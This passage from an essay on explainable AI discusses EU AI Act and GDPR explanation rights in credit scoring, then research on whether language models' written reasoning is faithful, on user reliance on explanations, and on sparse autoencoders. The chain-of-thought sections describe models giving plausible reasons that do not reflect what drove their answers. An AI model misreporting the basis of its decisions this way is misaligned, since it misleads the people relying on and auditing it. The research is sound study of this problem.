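| What it covers | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | How to interpret and use the system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Which decisions or systems | Automated decisions with serious effects | High-risk systems | Decisions based on the output of most systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring |
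| Applies from | 2018 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026, with a large exception |

Article 13 was due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. It will now apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Once the EU has published references to the standards, companies that follow them will be presumed to comply, so standards bodies will largely determine what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice.

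Article 86 is in a different chapter, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, which the postponement doesn't cover, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the amended Act exempts high-risk systems already in use when the main rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, the exemption covers every private credit-scoring system now in use, and it applies to the banks that use them as well as the developers. As of December 2026, a refused applicant therefore has a right under Article 86 that she probably can't enforce against a private bank.

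Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and CK could rely on the GDPR. The new right should matter more to people when a loan officer decides their application with the help of a model. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC says it wants these explanations to enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which is the purpose the CJEU found in the GDPR.

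### Can existing methods meet these duties?

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is fairly hopeful about existing methods. It derives desirable properties from each provision of the AI Act and ranks the methods by them. Those that do well on faithfulness and robustness come near the top for several provisions. Günther and colleagues also think existing methods could help with both articles, provided the company states what readers can and can't conclude.

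The highest-ranked method may still not be good enough. Article 13 is about appropriate use, and heat maps in the hospital trial did little to stop clinicians from following biased predictions.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* raises a different doubt, that the two sides may have opposing interests. Dun & Bradstreet was still resisting disclosure when the CJEU ruled, more than five years after it lost in the Austrian court. A company in that position has a strong incentive to exploit a free choice of explanation method. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue for "justifiable" rather than explainable AI. It also notes that the EU's consumer credit rules use wording similar to the GDPR's, so the interpretation of one is a guide to the other.

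The doubters have the stronger argument when a company sends only a single SHAP chart or counterfactual. But the CJEU placed the duty to explain on the company and did not require any particular method. A company could meet much of that duty by giving the customer a copy of her record, explaining plainly how each item counted, and answering her questions about what would have changed the result. The judgment does not exempt companies whose models are too complicated for this, so they may have to use simpler ones.

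## Language models: written explanations and internal features

Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to build a language model that is interpretable by design. Switching to a simpler model is therefore hardly an option, though a lender can do so when its credit model is too complicated to explain. People who want to understand a language model have mostly relied on text the model writes about its own answers, or on patterns researchers extract from its internal numbers. Both kinds of explanation are newer than LIME and SHAP, but the complaints about goals and users largely apply to them too.

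### Reasoning before an answer and reasons given afterwards

Suppose the bank asks a language model to assess a loan application. The model may write several paragraphs weighing the applicant's income against her missed payments before recommending a refusal. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning, and developers train "reasoning models" to produce a lot of it. Alternatively, the model may recommend a refusal first and write a justification if asked.

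A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. Reasoning written before an answer can therefore influence it, while a justification written afterwards can't. But neither has to describe how the model reached its answer, because the model computes each word with billions of numerical operations that the text need not record. If loan refusal letters in its training data often give missed payments as the reason, the model can write a convincing sentence about missed payments even when the applicant's postcode made the difference. Reasoning written first may also have no effect on the answer, because the application alone may be enough to produce it.

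*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the model's reasoning. Users often see neither the reasoning itself nor a justification.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by adding mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrasing it and checking whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. These experiments predate today's reasoning models, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found to be generally more faithful, though not entirely.

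### One set of answers, three rates of faithfulness

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers now commonly add a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a wrong answer. They look at the cases where the model switches to that answer and count the reasoning as faithful if it acknowledges the hint.

The measured rate of faithfulness depends on the classifier. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to 10,276 such cases from 12 models. A search for telltale phrases rated 74.4% of the cases faithful. Adding a panel of language models to judge the cases that the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. The third classifier, another language model called Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer and rated 69.7% of the cases faithful.

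The gap was widest for hints that invite a model to defer to someone's opinion. The panel method rated 97.3% of those cases faithful, and Sonnet rated 53.9% faithful. Young attributes the gap to a difference in standards, one requiring only that the reasoning mention the hint and the other that it present the answer as depending on the hint. A model that writes "the professor suggests B, but let me check" and then argues for B mentions the hint without saying that it influenced the answer. The choice of method also affects comparisons between models, since one of the 12 models ranked first by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet's judgments.

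*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short account can leave out one influence and still be right about the others. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) splits faithfulness into separate properties: whether the reasoning is enough to determine the answer, whether it covers everything that influenced the answer, and whether it is necessary for the answer. One of the paper's measures ranked two models in the opposite order to the one the researchers had predicted.

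The criticism that explainable AI lacks clear goals also applies to language models. As with saliency maps, researchers have several tests of faithfulness but don't agree on which property they want explanations to have.

### Can an explanation predict what the model does next?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from a clearer goal. A faithful explanation, they argue, should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Their test goes like this:

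1. A model answers a question, such as whether a certain patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. Another language model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient.
3. The predictor guesses again after reading the explanation.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

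If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the score is one third.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Each model's own explanations helped, with scores between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about the model that an outsider can't supply.

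For 5% to 15% of the questions, depending on the model, every predictor guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it did swerve when the men and women swapped places.

This is good evidence that the explanations are informative. It is weaker evidence that they would help people, because language models made the predictions. An explanation can also predict a model's behaviour without describing the computation behind it. For someone auditing loan decisions, though, an explanation that reliably predicts behaviour may be faithful enough.

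### What 308 people did with explanations

Most people who use a chatbot mainly want to know whether its answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied explanations in the everyday sense of details that support an answer, without assuming that these details describe the model.

Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw responses from "Theta", a fictional model, which the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT. Half of the responses were wrong, half included an explanation, and half included links to three sources, with each participant seeing all eight combinations once. Participants never learned how accurate Theta was.

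| What people saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised people's agreement with right answers by about nine percentage points on average, but they also raised agreement with wrong answers by about seven. Sources shown without an explanation helped people tell the two apart better, raising agreement with right answers by six points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by ten.

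In the first row, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked trivia questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers tended to sound more plausible. They acknowledge that this may limit how far the results generalise. Sources alone gave the best accuracy here, but if people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 57% of the time, they would be most accurate with both an explanation and sources.

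Sources may help less outside the experiment. The links in the study were real and mostly accurate, which Kim and colleagues say is not always true of commercial systems. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click, but this may be because more careful people click more.

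Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer as yes, then put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The two groups of answers were to different questions, which may account for part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that systems could highlight such contradictions.

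### Newer experiments disagree about wrong answers

Palod and colleagues used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were meant to be too hard for their participants to solve. Five groups of 25 people judged whether an AI's answers were right, and half of them were. These shares follow from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report:

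| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Justification written afterwards | 75% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The justifications had much the same effect as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Palod and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate overall (60.4% in both groups), and with about 100 wrong answers per group, a six-point gap could easily be chance.

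Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit from showing people ChatGPT-5's explanations for questions from the American law school admission test. The model's answers were right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, and people who also saw its explanations were right 72.5% of the time. The group that saw explanations accepted more of the model's right answers (89% against 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). About two thirds of the gain came from accepting right answers.

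When the same researchers used visual puzzles, explanations gave no significant benefit over the AI's answer alone. In one version, 27 people saw the answer and then the explanation, which made them more confident but no more accurate.

One possible reason for the difference is that a law school question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, which a trivia question doesn't. But explanations written by experts for the law school questions raised accuracy only to 55.5%, so this can't be the whole story. With 20 people per group, the size of the effect is also very uncertain. (The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting errors, which suggests that one of them is a slip.)

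In these experiments, explanations have led people to accept more wrong answers, fewer, or about the same number. A company that adds explanations to a chatbot therefore can't assume that they will help its users catch mistakes. But researchers are now testing this on people, so the criticism that explainable AI neglects its users is weaker here than the criticism that it lacks clear goals.

### Turning a model's numbers into concepts

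While a language model processes a text, it represents each word by a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things, so reading the list directly tells a researcher little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the model's list of numbers, b is a constant, and each d is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the list. Each f measures how strongly its direction is present, and most of them are zero. Training balances reproducing x accurately against using few directions at a time. Afterwards, someone reads the texts in which a direction is most active and gives that direction a label, such as "late payments". Another language model often does the labelling.

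Researchers call these directions features, or sometimes concepts. They are internal features, unlike input variables such as income.

Besides the missing definition of a concept, Moshkovitz and colleagues object that the researcher has to choose how sparse the combination should be, and that the literature has no account of how this setting relates to what the features explain. Suppose one setting produces a single feature for loans, and another produces separate features for mortgages and student debt. Both may reproduce the model's numbers well, and the method gives no reason to call either set the model's real concepts.

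Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse autoencoder can reproduce data accurately and still miss most of the features that produced it. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which ones the autoencoders should find. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Haufe and colleagues recommend this kind of check for attribution methods, and it has the same weakness here, since the artificial data may not resemble real language models.

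### Simple methods as competitors

Researchers can test whether a feature is useful even if nobody can say whether it is correct. One use is steering, which means changing a model's internal numbers so that its output changes in a chosen way. For example, a researcher might strengthen a feature for the sea to make the model mention the sea in its answers. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that even simple alternatives, such as asking for the desired topic in the prompt, did better than sparse autoencoders.

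In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of the model's internal numbers fitted to labelled examples. Probes also take little compute. The team decided to lower the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* likewise found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on tasks where they had first looked promising, such as spotting spurious correlations.

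That December, the DeepMind team described a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks and now measured progress on concrete stand-in tasks. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. This is close to what critics of XAI had wanted for years, though the tasks needn't involve a user.

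Later work has partly defended sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised procedure to select and label features, and came close to the performance of the benchmark's fine-tuning method, which retrains a small part of the model. They also found evidence that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering, contrary to earlier work. This is encouraging for steering, but it makes the meaning of the sparsity setting even less clear. Someone who already has labelled examples of the concept could instead use them to train a probe or fine-tune the model.

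Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the results in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but argue that the method is especially good at discovering unknown ones. A bank that suspects its model uses postcodes can test for that directly. If it doesn't know what might be wrong, it can't collect labelled examples, but a list of active features might give it somewhere to start. This seems to me the most promising case for the method, and also the hardest to test, because nobody knows in advance what there is to discover. Researchers can get around that by planting a problem in a model and checking whether the features reveal it.

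### Enough information, and a reader who used little of it

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman ran a small audit of this kind. They trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the two at random and had it continue the text. The auditor had to say whether the model was the one trained on toxic comments. As an explanation, the auditor saw one to five of the most important internal features, described by another language model, Qwen3-14B.

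For a perfect reasoner, the value of the features increased up to three features and then levelled off. Three features alone provided nearly all of the possible improvement. The actual auditor was again Qwen3-14B, used in place of a person. One or two features did not improve its accuracy, three improved it by 2 percentage points, and five by 4.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that the reader failed to extract much of the available information, and suggest interventions such as training. They are probably right, but the comparison put the reader at a disadvantage. The perfect reasoner knows from the data how often each group of features goes with each model. Qwen got a prompt with a single case and no practice, so it had to guess what the features implied. It also had to say whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which differs slightly from the question the benchmark scored. A human auditor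 with feedback might do much better, but the experiment didn't test humans. Since the features did contain the information, the next step is to help a reader use it rather than to build a better autoencoder.

### Does basic science need a user?

Many researchers who study the inside of networks would say that they aren't trying to help an auditor, at least not yet. Moshkovitz and colleagues aim their criticism mainly at methods that claim to be useful to someone, and they exempt research that studies model internals mainly for scientific understanding.

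*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. It argues that such understanding makes it much easier to find out what is really going on, and points to progress in isolating simple circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. A reply to the DeepMind post argues that it was nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs would change the world, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected uses.

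This defence answers the complaint about users well, but the research still needs a clear goal. Astronomers could check Newton's mechanics against the movements of the planets long before engineers had much use for it. Researchers should be able to check a claim that a direction represents "late payments" in a similar way, for instance by predicting what the model will do without that direction and then removing it. The defence also doesn't apply when researchers promise to help auditors but test only how well their features reproduce the model's numbers.

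In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) consider the user's perspective. After a relative in high school asked whether he could use ChatGPT for homework, they tested it by asking for a summary of one of their own papers. The summary contained made-up author names and described the paper's framework as having three dimensions instead of two. One of them nearly missed the extra dimension, even though he had helped write the paper.

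They ask how knowing what activates neuron #2142 would have helped the student. Users can't inspect most commercial models, and the raw numbers would mean nothing to them if they could. For most users, they argue, opening the black box is therefore the wrong aim. A better test is whether an explanation tells people something they can do.

Some of their alternatives don't require looking inside the model. A system could break a question into smaller ones that the user can check more easily, and test whether the model makes things up. It could also show what other people did with its advice. In their example, an AI recommends a price to a salesman called Aziz and lists the features behind it. He follows the recommendation and loses the client. He might have acted differently if he had known that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the AI's price, or that a director had recently sold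 at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts.

This advice seems right for the student and the salesman. But if colleagues all trust the AI too much, a record of what they did will pass their mistakes on to Aziz. The model's developers also can't use such a record to find out why ChatGPT invents authors. Because developers can inspect the model's internals, they are the obvious people to test internal features on. For instance, a study could give some developers the features and others only a probe and a prompt, then see who fixes the fault first.
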